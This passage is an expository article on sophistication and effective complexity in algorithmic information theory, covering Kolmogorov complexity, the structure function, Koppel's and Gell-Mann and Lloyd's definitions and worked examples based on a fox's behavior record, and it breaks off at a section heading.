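# Sophistication and effective complexity as measures of the meaningful part of behavior

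## Background: shortest descriptions, typical elements and two-part descriptions

Sophistication and effective complexity measure how much structure an object has, rather than how many bits it takes to specify the object in full. Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in the 1980s, and the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced effective complexity in the 1990s. Both measures belong to algorithmic information theory, which equates the information in an object with the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They split that shortest description into one part for the object's regularities and another for its incidental details, and count only the bits in the first part.

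Such a split is needed whenever someone has a record but no account of what produced it. Suppose a zoologist logs everything a fox does for a month as one long string of zeros and ones. The log mixes patterns, such as hunting at dusk and sleeping in the same den, with accidents, such as which side of a tree the fox passed on the ninth evening. The zoologist would want a way to separate the two that does not depend on prior beliefs about foxes. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give an example from astronomy, dividing a series of observations of heavenly bodies into the laws of gravity, with their parameter settings, and the measurement errors.

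An agent's goal can help compress a record of its behavior. Someone who knows that a fox is feeding cubs under a certain oak can use that fact and a map to predict where most of its journeys end, and needs extra words only for the detours. A goal also stays the same while the particular movements vary, which is roughly what "regularity" means. An agent's behavior string is its record of actions, or its table from observations to actions, written as one finite string. If mathematics supplied a unique division of every behavior string into a regular and an accidental part, one might hope to read the goal off the regular part without guessing at motives, though a limp, a habit and the terrain also leave regularities in the record.

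### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts on a fixed universal computer (one that can simulate any other computer). Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short program can print a one 10,000 times. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A program that can read another string y may need fewer bits to produce x, and the conditional complexity K(x|y) is the number of bits in the shortest such program. It is a few bits if y is a copy of x, and about K(x) if y is unrelated to x.

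Claude Shannon's information theory, the older of the two, assigns information to a random source, whereas K applies to a single string. Shannon's theory therefore requires probabilities for all the messages the source might have sent, and a behavior string usually comes without them. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes Kolmogorov on this point. He thought the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to a novel.

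The value of K depends on the choice of universal computer, but switching computers changes it by at most a constant. For example, a LISP program of some length C can translate Java programs into LISP. Placing this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most C bits, where C is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. This result is the invariance theorem. Equations in the subject therefore hold "up to a constant", meaning that the two sides differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string. This is a real limitation for short strings, since the translator may be longer than the string. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that an isolated statement of the form "K(a) = b" does not mean much, and that the theory is about what happens as strings grow.

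Most strings have no short description. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k strings can have K below k. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses this count to show that the large majority of strings are random. The fraction of n-bit strings with K(x) below n − c is therefore smaller than 2^−c. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A string is incompressible if no program for it is appreciably shorter than the string itself, and fair coin tosses almost always produce such a string.

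No program computes K. If one did, another program could use it to go through all strings in order until it found an x with K(x) of at least m, and then print x. That second program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly 2 log m bits to hold m, so for large m it is shorter than m bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that prints x can be shorter than K(x). One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but in general one can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and later output x.

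*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recounts Chaitin's 1974 theorem that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though nearly all strings have nearly maximal complexity. We can therefore be almost certain that a particular long run of coin tosses is incompressible but have no way to prove it.

### Why K does not measure structure

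A string of fair coin tosses has nearly the highest K possible for its length, but it has no pattern. If K measured the meaningful part of behavior, an agent that tossed a coin before every action would score higher than the fox with its cubs. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) likewise attributes the high complexity of a random string to a lack of compressible structure rather than an elaborate internal arrangement. A string of 10,000 ones has a very low K and also has hardly any structure. A measure of structure should therefore be low when K is very high or very low, so it cannot simply rise or fall with K.

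### Finite sets as models

The remedy, which goes back to Kolmogorov, is to describe x in two steps: name a finite set S of strings that contains x, then give the position of x in a list of the members of S. The set is the model. In this two-part description, the model part is a program that lists all the members of S and halts, and the shortest such program has length K(S). The data part is the position, or index, of x in the list. It takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members and the logarithm has base 2. (Probability distributions can take the place of sets, as they do in Gell-Mann and Lloyd's work, and so can computable functions.) Since a computer can produce x from the two parts together,

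K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S|, up to a constant.

A good model should be simple, and x should be typical of it. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, explain typicality with coin tosses. The set of all n-bit strings is a very simple model, since one need only give n to name it. Yet it is unacceptable as an explanation of n zeros in a row, or of a string with a marked excess of ones, or of one in which zeros and ones alternate, although a fair coin produces each of these with exactly the same probability, 2^−n, as any other string. What sets them apart is that they have descriptions much shorter than their index. The randomness deficiency of x in S is the size of that gap:

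d(x|S) = log|S| − K(x|S).

Given S, x can always be described by its index, so the deficiency cannot fall below zero by more than a constant. x is a typical element of S when the deficiency is small, and a large deficiency means that x has some regularity that S does not capture. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi explain in *Algorithmic Statistics* that if x shares a simple property with only a few members of S, it can be described more briefly by its position in the list of members with that property. Atypical elements are rare in every set, since the fraction of members with a deficiency above β is less than 2^−β (*On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms*, 2017).

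Typicality alone is not enough. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives a simple counterexample. Toss a coin 2,000 times to get two unrelated 1,000-bit strings, x and y, and take the set {x, y} as a model for x. The deficiency of x in this set is at most about one bit, because log 2 = 1. But describing the set takes about 2,000 bits, half of them for y, so the whole description is about 1,000 bits longer than necessary. The length of the whole description, K(S) + log|S|, must therefore also be about as small as K(x). A set S that meets this condition is a sufficient model for x (an "algorithmic sufficient statistic" in the literature), and x is automatically typical of it.

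### A string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones

Suppose each bit of a string records whether a fox was hunting during one of 1,000 intervals. It was hunting in 100 of them, with no further pattern. Let the model be the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. Naming this set takes two numbers, 1,000 and 100, at about 10 bits each, so the model part is about 20 bits. The set has roughly 2^464 members, so the index that identifies the string within it takes about 464 bits. The total is about 484 bits, against 1,000 for writing the string out literally. Grünwald and Vitányi treat the general case of n bits with k ones, and for most such strings this two-part description is the shortest possible, up to a constant. The string looks like the record of a coin that lands on one a tenth of the time, and the model part gives that rate and the string's length.

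The figure of 20 bits leaves out some overhead. A program has to mark where one number stops and the next begins, and the two numbers take about 31 bits in the standard self-delimiting code for integers. The instructions for listing the set add a constant that depends on the computer.

The set of all 1,000-bit strings is another model for the same string x. Describing this set takes 10 fewer bits, but the index of x in it is 1,000 bits long. Anyone who has the set can still describe x in about 474 bits by giving the number of ones and then the index among strings with that number. The randomness deficiency is therefore about 526 bits, because the model doesn't capture the scarcity of ones. A string can also be atypical of the better model, the set of strings with 100 ones. One hundred ones followed by 900 zeros belongs to that set but takes only a few bits to describe, so nearly all of its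 464-bit index is unnecessary.

The string that repeats 01 five hundred times is much simpler. The shortest description of a string with a repeating unit is at most the length of the unit plus a term that grows like log n, as *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) notes. Here that is 2 bits for the unit and about 9 for the number 500. Counting ones would not reveal the pattern, because half the bits are ones, as in a fair coin's output, and the index of the string among all strings with 500 ones takes about 995 bits. The sensible model is the set that contains only this string. For a fair-coin string, the sensible model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and the description is about 10 bits longer than the literal string because it must also specify the length.

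| String of 1,000 bits | Model | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ones in no particular order | All 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones | 20 | 464 | 484 |
| 01 repeated 500 times | The string alone | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Fair-coin tosses | All 1,000-bit strings | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The total, which approximates K, is far larger for the coin tosses than for the other two strings. The model parts are all tiny, because a long model part requires regularities that take many bits to state, and none of the three strings has such regularities.

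### More than one shortest description

The model in the table is a sensible choice, but the tests of typicality and length do not require it. The set {x}, where x is again the string with 100 ones, also passes both tests. Its model part is a program for x, about 484 bits long, and its data part is empty because log 1 = 0. The total is as short as before, and x is trivially typical because it is the set's only member. This division treats everything in the record as structure, including the accidents of which intervals the fox hunted in.

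Many sets lie in between, such as the set of all strings that agree with x on its first 500 bits and have 100 ones overall. If 50 of the ones fall in the first half, the model part is about 256 bits and the data part about 230, for a total of 486. Moving more or less of x into the model can make the model part almost any length between 20 and 484 bits, with almost no increase in the total.

So the length of the shortest description does not determine how to divide it. Gács and colleagues compare this to a painting, in which the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. They wanted a mathematical condition that would force a sensible division, so they used Ockham's razor and chose the simplest of the sufficient models of x, called the minimal sufficient model. For most strings with 100 ones, this is the 20-bit set,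 and the positions of the ones count as accident. K(x) has a definite value only up to a constant, so "about as short as K(x)" must allow some excess. A person has to choose how many extra bits to allow, and this number is called the slack.

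## Kolmogorov's proposal and Koppel's sophistication, 1973 to 1991

Kolmogorov set a limit on a set's complexity and asked how small a set containing x could be within that limit. Raising the limit bit by bit gives a curve for each string, which shows how much each extra bit of model shortens the index. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* (2006) describes the proposal as non-probabilistic statistics, since a model is judged against a single observed string.

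### The talks of 1973 and 1974

Some works date the proposal to 1973 and others to 1974. Both dates are right, because Kolmogorov gave two talks, which Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin traced in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023). In June 1973 Kolmogorov spoke at a symposium on information theory in Tallinn, Estonia, but did not publish the talk. On 16 April 1974 he spoke to the Moscow Mathematical Society, which printed a short abstract. In 1985 the information theorist Thomas Cover described the Tallinn talk but placed it in 1974. Semenov and colleagues think this was most probably a slip, since the symposium's volume of abstracts dates it 18 to 23 June 1973.

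Accounts differ on which curve Kolmogorov presented in his Tallinn talk. In 1985 Cover described it as a curve of set sizes, but in 1989, writing with Péter Gács and Robert Gray, he described it as "a variant of" a curve of randomness deficiencies. The only first-hand evidence is a photograph by Terrence Fine that shows the definition with set sizes on the board. Together, the photograph and the 1974 abstract favor Cover's earlier account. The difference matters little, because mathematicians later proved that the two curves nearly coincide.

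Semenov and colleagues note that Wallace and Boulton had proposed a version of the two-part description of data before Kolmogorov, in 1968, for classifying measurements.

### How to read the structure function

Kolmogorov's curve is the structure function of x:

h(k) = the least log|S| over all finite sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

The curve never rises, since any set allowed under a lower limit is also allowed under a higher one. When k is just large enough for a description of the length n, the smallest available set is usually the set of all n-bit strings, so h(k) = n. When k reaches K(x), the set {x} becomes available and h(k) = 0.

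No two-part description is shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, so on a graph of h(k) against k, the curve lies on or above the line k + h(k) = K(x). Its height above the line is the number of extra bits in the two-part description. The curve meets the line at sufficient models, and the leftmost meeting point is the minimal sufficient model. Cover wrote k\*(x) for the complexity at that point. In their 1991 textbook, he and Joy Thomas required only that the curve come within a slack c of the line, where c is a small constant.

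After the curve meets the line, the two stay close together. Cutting a set in half takes one more bit of model, to say which half contains x, and shortens the index by one bit, so an extra bit of model can always save about one bit of index. Before the meeting point, extra bits of model can save far more than that. The table gives approximate values for the three 1,000-bit strings of the previous section, again ignoring overhead.

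| String of 1,000 bits | h(10) | h(20) | h(484) | h(1,010) | k\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ones in no particular order | 1,000 | 464 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 01 repeated 500 times | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fair-coin tosses | 1,000 | 990 | 526 | 0 | 10 |

For the string with 100 ones, the curve starts 526 bits above the line. Adding ten bits to the model to encode the number of ones shortens the index by 536 bits and brings the curve down to the line. The next 464 bits encode only the positions of the ones and shorten the index by only 464 bits.

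In the 1974 abstract, Kolmogorov used the curve to separate two senses of "random". He called a string with no simple description random "in the negative sense". He called it "positively probabilistically random" only if its curve reaches some value at a small k and then falls by about one bit for each bit of model. The coin tosses and the string with 100 ones both meet this condition. A string that is random only in the negative sense takes many bits to describe but is not typical of any simple set. Later theorems about the possible shapes of the curve showed that such strings exist, but according to Vitányi, Kolmogorov questioned whether they can occur in nature.

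If the fox's record were random in the positive sense, a few simple habits plus chance would account for all of it, whereas no short list of habits would be enough if the record were random only in the negative sense.

### Koppel's definition

Moshe Koppel, then at Queens College in New York, began with the source of the string. Semenov and colleagues quote his 1988 chapter *Structure*, where he asks how much planning must have gone into generating a string. If an unknown source is broadcasting it, what is "the minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute to that source"? The zoologist with the log faces much the same question. The answer is only a lower bound, because a fox may plan much more than its record requires.

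For Koppel, a description of x is a pair (P, D), in which P is a program and D is the data from which P produces x. P must be total, meaning that it gives an output for every input. Write H(x) for the length of the shortest description, which plays the part of K(x). The sophistication of x with slack c is then

soph_c(x) = the least |P| over all pairs (P, D) that describe x and satisfy |P| + |D| ≤ H(x) + c.

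The program P is the model part of the description, and its input D is the data part. Koppel treated the possible outputs of P as the class of strings that share the structure of x. For a string of coin tosses, P only needs to copy its input, so the sophistication is low. It is also low for a string of 10,000 ones, because the whole description is short.

Koppel's definition is almost Kolmogorov's in another form. If D has m bits, running P on all m-bit inputs gives a finite set that contains x and has at most 2^m members, so the index of x in the set takes at most m bits. P and m together describe that set. The conversion works only because P always halts. Without that condition, a single universal program could also serve as P for every string, and sophistication would be trivial. Koppel also started from the other axis of the graph, fixing a permitted height c above the line and asking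 for the smallest k at which the curve is that low.

The definitions also differ because Koppel required every description of a string to describe all its prefixes, or initial segments, too. A program can then read its data bit by bit and extend its output as it goes, which suits an infinite sequence. Chedid's *On Natural Representations of Objects* gives Koppel's definition for infinite strings, and Vitányi places Koppel's work in the study of compressing and predicting such sequences.

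Vitányi also writes that Koppel was unaware of the connection with statistics when he coined the word "sophistication". That may be true of Koppel's earliest work, but his 1988 chapter cites Cover's 1985 paper for the idea of a two-part description, so by then he had secondhand access to Kolmogorov's proposal.

### A string of doubled bits

Plus Magazine's *Information is sophistication* illustrates the definition with the string 000011111100110011. Its bits come in equal pairs, 00 or 11, in an order that looks random. One can therefore describe it by the program "write each bit twice" and the data 001110101, which has 9 bits, half as many as the string. The program is total, since it can double any input.

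This division is only an illustration, because the string is so short. Suppose that on some computer the doubling program takes 60 bits and a program that copies its input takes 20 (both figures are invented). The full description then takes 60 + 9 = 69 bits with doubling and 20 + 18 = 38 with copying, so the shorter description doesn't use the pattern. For much longer strings of the same kind, doubling gives a much shorter description than copying.

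| Length of string (bits) | Doubling program (bits) | Data (bits) | Total (bits) | Total with the copying program (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60 | 9 | 69 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 500 | 560 | 1,020 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 500,000 | 500,060 | 1,000,020 |

The model part stays at 60 bits while the data part grows by one bit for every two bits of string. At 1,000 bits, copying takes 460 more bits in total than doubling. If no other short program does as well, the sophistication is 60 for any slack below 460 and drops to 20 once the slack reaches 460. With sets as models, the model part would vary slightly, because naming the set of doubled strings of a given length also means stating that length. This adds about 19 bits for the longest string in the table. Koppel's rule about prefixes removes the need to state the length, since the program stops when its data run out.

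The example also shows how sophistication relates to prediction. Someone who has found the doubling program can predict every second bit of the continuation with certainty, but the data don't help predict the others. In his 1987 paper *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel called sophistication the size of the "projectible" part of the minimal description. The word comes from the philosophy of induction, where a projectible regularity is one that we may extend to cases we haven't seen.

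Which part of a string counts as data depends on the kind of model. For a string of thirteen copies of 10, Vitányi suggests a machine that repeats the pair and takes the number 13 as input, and he treats the number of repetitions as the accidental part. The previous section modeled a similar string with a one-member set, which put the number of repetitions into the model. Vitányi's division is better if the recording stopped at an arbitrary moment. But if the number is a feature of the behavior, as when an animal always calls thirteen times, it belongs in the model.

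### Planning, depth and biological organization

Koppel's boldest claim concerned logical depth, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett. Depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from a program of nearly minimal length. Bennett wanted to separate objects he thought trivial, such as a gas or a perfect crystal, from those he thought contained evidence of a long causal history, such as the human body or the digits of π. Biology was central to his proposal. Semenov and colleagues recount that he considered an extremely long evolutionary process the most probable explanation of organized information such as DNA.

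Koppel wrote in 1987 that sophistication formalizes the planning that went into a string and depth formalizes its "evolvedness". He claimed that for infinite strings the two are equivalent up to a constant, after a suitable translation between program length and running time. If that were right, the amount of planning one must attribute to an organism's source would also measure how long the organism took to evolve.

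In his thesis, *Useful Information*, Antunes (2002) points out that the proof was wrong and that Koppel had changed the definition of depth by admitting only total programs. He also shows that sophistication and depth can differ.

A related result does hold for finite strings. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues proved it in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), and Semenov and colleagues think this was the first proof in this form. Let B(k) be the longest time for which any program of at most k bits runs before halting. The shortest program that outputs x within B(k) steps has length about k + h(k), with errors of order log n. The upper bound on this length is the easier half to prove. If a k-bit program lists a set S, it finishes within B(k) steps, and adding the index of x turns it into a program for x that runs hardly any longer.

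This relation between structure and running time is much coarser than the one Koppel hoped for, because B(k) grows faster than any computable function. Computing n digits of π takes many steps, but about log n bits are enough to specify a number larger than the running time. The digits of π are therefore shallow on this scale and have low sophistication, although Bennett had chosen them as an example of a nontrivial history.

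Any division into program and data is also difficult to apply to living things. Grassberger (2012) raises this problem for depth in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, a reprint of lectures he gave in Mexico in 1989, using the extinction of the dinosaurs as his example. To an outside observer, the environmental changes that killed them were a large random fluctuation. We would not exist without those changes, so Grassberger thinks we must count them as part of the program. His example concerns meaning, but Koppel's definition assigns bits to program or data by length alone, so it cannot determine which accidents matter to us.

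### Dependence on the machine

The choice of computer matters more for sophistication than for K. A translator of 200 bits makes little difference to the K of a million coin tosses. But the sophistication of the doubled-bits string is 60 bits however long the string becomes, so a difference of 200 bits could outweigh it. On a computer with a built-in doubling instruction, the program might take only five bits. A comparison between two agents with modest sophistication could therefore give different results on different machines.

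Koppel and Henri Atlan addressed this problem in a 1991 paper, describing their theory in the title as "almost machine-independent". Grassberger accepted the result and reported that sophistication can be defined so that it does not depend on the computer. Vitányi, however, found Koppel's treatment of infinite sequences so technically vague that it had no bearing on his own theory. The definition of sophistication for finite strings does not rely on this result, but comparisons of small values do, and it seems safer to call sophistication almost machine-independent than fully so.

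### Grassberger's objection

Grassberger's objection applies even if the computer is fixed. He pictured a graph of the length of the best description against the number N of symbols described. In simple cases the graph approaches a straight line whose slope is the number of new data bits per symbol. The line's height at N = 0 is the length of the program proper, which is the sophistication. For the doubled bits, the description is 60 + N/2 bits long, so the slope is 1/2 and the sophistication is 60 bits.

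Now take a source that depends on a real number, such as a coin that lands on one with some fixed probability. N tosses reveal the probability only to within an error of about 1/√N, so a good description states it to that precision, which takes ½ log N bits. For a model with r such parameters, the average length of a good description is about

aN + (r/2) log N,

where a is the average number of bits of new information per symbol. The second term belongs to the model part, and it grows without limit. Sophistication is therefore infinite for an endless sequence of tosses of a typical biased coin, which is about as simple a random source as one could ask for. Grassberger regarded this as a weakness that sophistication shares with most of the measures then on offer.

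We can check the formula on the string with 100 ones. At a rate of one tenth, each toss carries about 0.469 bits, so 1,000 tosses need 469 bits, and stating the rate to the useful precision takes another 5. The total of 474 agrees with the earlier description by sets, which used 10 bits for the number of ones and 464 for the index (leaving out the bits for the length). The model part is 5 bits here and 10 in the description by sets, but it grows with log N in both.

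The growth is slow. A record of 10,000 intervals supports about 7 bits of information on how often a fox hunts, and a record of a million supports about 10. With 20 such parameters, a record of a million intervals supports about 200 bits. The growth also stops if the parameter has a short exact description. A program can state a probability of exactly one tenth in a fixed number of bits, whereas a typical real number has no finite description. For finite strings, the objection mainly affects comparisons between records of different lengths. If two foxes have the same habits and a zoologist watches one for longer, that fox will tend to have the more sophisticated record.

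Grassberger preferred a quantity from Shannon's theory, the effective measure complexity. It is the sum, over all k, of the uncertainty about the next symbol given the last k symbols minus the uncertainty given the whole past. It is zero for any coin, however biased, because past tosses do not help to predict the next one. It is finite for any process in which the next symbol depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones. However, it requires a probability distribution over sequences that does not change with time, which Grassberger considered its main drawback compared with sophistication. A fox whose habits change as its cubs grow up would not meet that condition.

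## Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity, 1994 to 2008

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann started from the everyday use of the word "complex". In an October 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, he explained that when people call the plot of a novel, a culture or a big business conglomerate complex, they mean that it would take a long time to describe all its regularities. He defined effective complexity as the length of a very compact description of those regularities.

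Gell-Mann presented effective complexity to general readers in his book *The Quark and the Jaguar* (1994). He and Seth Lloyd then gave it a mathematical form in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). In *Effective Complexity* (2004), they granted that capturing every notion of complexity would take a great many quantities, but thought that this one came closest to what people usually mean by the word.

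Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted a measure that is low for both complete order and complete disorder. In the interview, Gell-Mann gave the example of the second million bits of π. Someone who sees these bits without explanation will probably take them for a random string, which has very little effective complexity. If a friend then explains where the bits come from, the person learns that the string is very simple, and its effective complexity is still very low. The estimate of K, however, falls from about a million bits to only a few.

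New knowledge can also change the estimate of effective complexity. The energy levels of atomic nuclei appear to need many rules to describe them. Gell-Mann believed that two simple theories, quantum chromodynamics and quantum electrodynamics, would together predict all the levels, though the computation was so long that nobody had finished it. A physicist who did not know these theories could easily conclude that the energy levels had high effective complexity.

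### The rule of 1996

The 1996 paper describes effective complexity as roughly the length of a compact description of the "identified regularities" of an entity. Because this wording leaves open who identifies the regularities, Gell-Mann and Lloyd added a rule for comparing different sets of them. For each set, they added the effective complexity to an entropy term, which measures the information needed to describe the random aspects, and called the sum the total information. Among the sets with the least total information, the best is the one with the least effective complexity, subject to limits on computation time. They claimed that the result is "in many respects independent of the observer".

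In an example like the nuclei, a describer with unlimited computation time can use the two short theories, while one with little time may need a long list of separate rules.

Fuentes, in *Characterization of Complex Systems and the Evolution of Scientific Theories*, points out that the paper also provides a framework for inference. The rule can be used to choose a theory as well as to measure an object. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) presented it this way in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, where they imagined a scientist who has a single string x from an unknown random process and wants a good guess at the process. They turned the rule into a precise definition with no limit on computation time.

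### Ensembles and total information

The scientist's candidate theories are ensembles, meaning computable probability distributions over strings. The complexity K(E) of an ensemble E is the length of the shortest program that computes the probability of any string to any desired accuracy. The program must also compute the entropy of E, a requirement Ay and colleagues added because they found an ensemble whose probabilities are computable but whose entropy is not.

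The entropy H(E) is the average of −log E(s) over the strings s that the ensemble E produces, where E(s) is the probability of s. (H always means entropy here, though in Koppel's formula it stood for the length of the shortest description.) Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to single out one outcome. If E gives equal probability to the members of a set S, then H(E) = log|S|, the length of an index in S.

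The total information of E is K(E) + H(E). A good theory should have a small K(E), because an explanation should be simple, and a small H(E), because it should favor some outcomes over others. Ay and colleagues illustrate the second point with a uniform distribution over a billion possible physical theories, which is easy to state but explains hardly anything about our world.

### The typicality test

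Entropy is an average over all the outcomes of an ensemble, so a low total of entropy and complexity does not guarantee that the ensemble describes x well. An ensemble might, for example, produce 1,000 zeros with probability 0.99 and otherwise pick a 1,000-bit string at random. Its entropy is about 10 bits, and its complexity is also small. Without a further test, this ensemble would count as an excellent theory of any 1,000-bit string.

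The further test is δ-typicality. A string x is δ-typical for E if

E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)),

where δ is zero or a small positive number. The ensemble above fails for nearly every string, since it gives each of them a probability of about 2^−1007 and the test with δ = 0 demands about 2^−10.

The formula comes from the behavior of long random sequences. The earlier coin, which lands on one a tenth of the time, has 469 bits of entropy over 1,000 tosses. Any string with exactly 100 ones has a probability of 2^−469, so it passes even with δ = 0. A string with 110 ones has a probability of about 2^−501 and passes only if δ is at least 0.07. Ten extra ones is only about one standard deviation, so many ordinary outcomes would fail with δ = 0. Over 100,000 tosses, a δ of 0.007 is enough for a string with one standard deviation of extra ones to pass. With any fixed positive δ, nearly all outcomes pass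 once the sequence is long enough.

This test is weaker than the randomness deficiency of the first section. A string of 1,000 zeros is δ-typical for the ensemble of fair-coin tosses, even though its deficiency there is nearly 1,000 bits. δ-typicality excludes ensembles that make x too improbable, but it can't exclude an ensemble for being too broad. A limit on total information excludes ensembles that are too broad. In this example, the coin-toss ensemble has a total of about 1,010 bits, while the string of zeros has a K of only about 10.

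### The entropy-complexity plane

One can plot each ensemble as a dot on a graph, with entropy on the horizontal axis and complexity on the vertical axis. Few dots lie near the bottom, because at most 2^n ensembles have a complexity of n bits. Ensembles with the same total information lie on a line along which complexity falls by one bit for each additional bit of entropy.

Now fix a string x and erase every ensemble for which x is not δ-typical. The remaining dots all lie approximately on or above the line where K(E) + H(E) = K(x). The reason is that anyone who has E can encode x in about −log E(x) bits, and the typicality test limits this to H(E)(1+δ). Adding the description of E gives

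K(x) ≤ K(E) + H(E)(1+δ), up to a constant.

With δ = 0, the total information therefore cannot be less than K(x) by more than a constant. With a positive δ, it can be as low as K(x)/(1+δ). For example, if K(x) is 484 bits and δ is 0.1, a dot may lie up to 44 bits below the line.

The ensemble that produces x with certainty, the counterpart of the set {x}, always has a dot close to where the line meets the vertical axis. The other good theories are those whose dots fall below a parallel line Δ bits higher. The slack Δ must be at least some constant that depends on the computer, or even the ensemble that always produces x might not qualify.

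Usually many dots are left. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's choice was the lowest of them, the simplest theory, and Ay and colleagues define the effective complexity of x accordingly:

EC(x) = the least K(E) over all ensembles E for which x is δ-typical and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

The table gives approximate positions for some ensembles when x is the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, again ignoring overhead. The string is δ-typical for each ensemble, even with δ = 0.

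| Ensemble | Entropy (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings, equally likely | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands on one a tenth of the time | 469 | 15 | 484 |
| All 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones, equally likely | 464 | 20 | 484 |
| Strings that share the first half of x and have 100 ones, equally likely | 230 | 256 | 486 |
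| x with certainty | 0 | 484 | 484 |

With a slack of 10 bits, every candidate except the ensemble of all 1,000-bit strings qualifies, and the biased coin is the simplest. The effective complexity is about 15 bits, compared with 20 for the simplest sufficient set. The coin's model is 5 bits shorter because it does not specify the exact number of ones, which adds 5 bits of entropy.

The plane is close to the graph of Kolmogorov's structure function with the axes exchanged. Ay and colleagues show that a set can replace an ensemble E with little loss. The set contains every string whose probability under E is at least 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)), including x. It has at most 2^(H(E)(1+δ)) members, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Effective complexity without further conditions is therefore roughly the complexity of the minimal sufficient model. For δ = 0, the discrepancies in complexity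 and slack are of order log n for a string of n bits. A positive δ makes the match less exact, because the slack for sets must grow by about δ times K(x).

### Low at both extremes

The precise definition clearly gives orderly strings the low values the physicists wanted. Whenever effective complexity is finite, it is at most K(x) + Δ, so a string with a short program has a low value. For disorderly strings, Ay and colleagues proved that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most log n plus a much smaller term, provided that the slack Δ is somewhat larger than the number of bits by which the string falls short of the maximum K. The proof uses the ensemble of all n-bit strings, which has entropy n and can be described by giving only the number n.

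Most strings are incompressible, so most strings have a low effective complexity. That raised the worry that all of them do, in which case the concept would be empty. Ay and colleagues showed that for every length n there is a string with an effective complexity of at least

(1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log n,

minus smaller terms. For a million bits and δ = 0, this is only about 20 bits short of the full length, before the smaller terms. Gell-Mann and Lloyd had mentioned effectively complex strings in 2004, but a proof that they exist had to draw on the non-stochastic strings of Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, which are not typical of any simple set. No simple random process would be likely to produce such a string, so the theorem does not say that complex novels or cultures resemble it.

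### Requiring that a property be explained

In the definition so far, the scientist cannot choose which features of x count as regularities. Gell-Mann and Lloyd thought it often useful to allow this choice, and Ay and colleagues do so with a constraint set C, a collection of ensembles to which the scientist restricts the search. EC(x|C) is the least complexity among the ensembles in C that pass the earlier tests.

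Their main example is a scientist who wants a theory of the present state of the universe, encoded as a string. That state includes the fine-structure constant, which is close to 1/137 and sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. A scientist who regards this value as an accident can accept a theory in which the constant might have been almost anything. Another scientist, who wants to explain the value, accepts only ensembles in which the constant's average is close to 1/137. This second scientist counts the constant among the regularities of the universe, so the effective complexity will tend to be higher.

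A constraint can also express what someone already knows about the source. A physicist who has measured microscopic properties of a gas in a container usually also knows something about its temperature or total energy, and a good theory has to agree with these facts.

Ay and colleagues express such requirements using observables, which are functions that assign a number to each string. The scientist chooses an interval around the observable's average value in an ensemble. The ensemble belongs to C only if the observable's value for x falls within that interval.

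Adding a constraint can never lower the effective complexity, because the value is the complexity of the simplest remaining candidate and a constraint only removes candidates. When no candidate survives, Ay and colleagues set the value to infinity.

The zoologist's fox shows how a constraint can raise the effective complexity. Suppose another record of 1,000 intervals also has 100 ones, 58 of them in the first half and 42 in the second. A coin with a single rate treats this difference as chance, which is reasonable, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one record out of ten. Giving each half its own rate lowers the entropy from 469 to 467 bits but adds about 5 bits to the model. The total rises by about 3 bits, so the single coin remains the simplest good theory, at about 15 bits. Now suppose it rained throughout the second half, and the zoologist wants the difference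 explained. If C requires an expected count near 58 for the first half, it excludes the single coin, and the effective complexity of the same record rises to about 20 bits (for any slack of more than 3 bits).

Ay and colleagues proved that if an incompressible string meets a constraint, its constrained effective complexity is at most about log n + K(C), where K(C) is the length of a program that decides whether a string meets the constraint. A constraint that takes 30 bits to state therefore adds at most about 30 bits to this bound. The result also requires the slack to be larger by K(C) and C to contain every computable mixture of its own ensembles.

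### Is the measure subjective?

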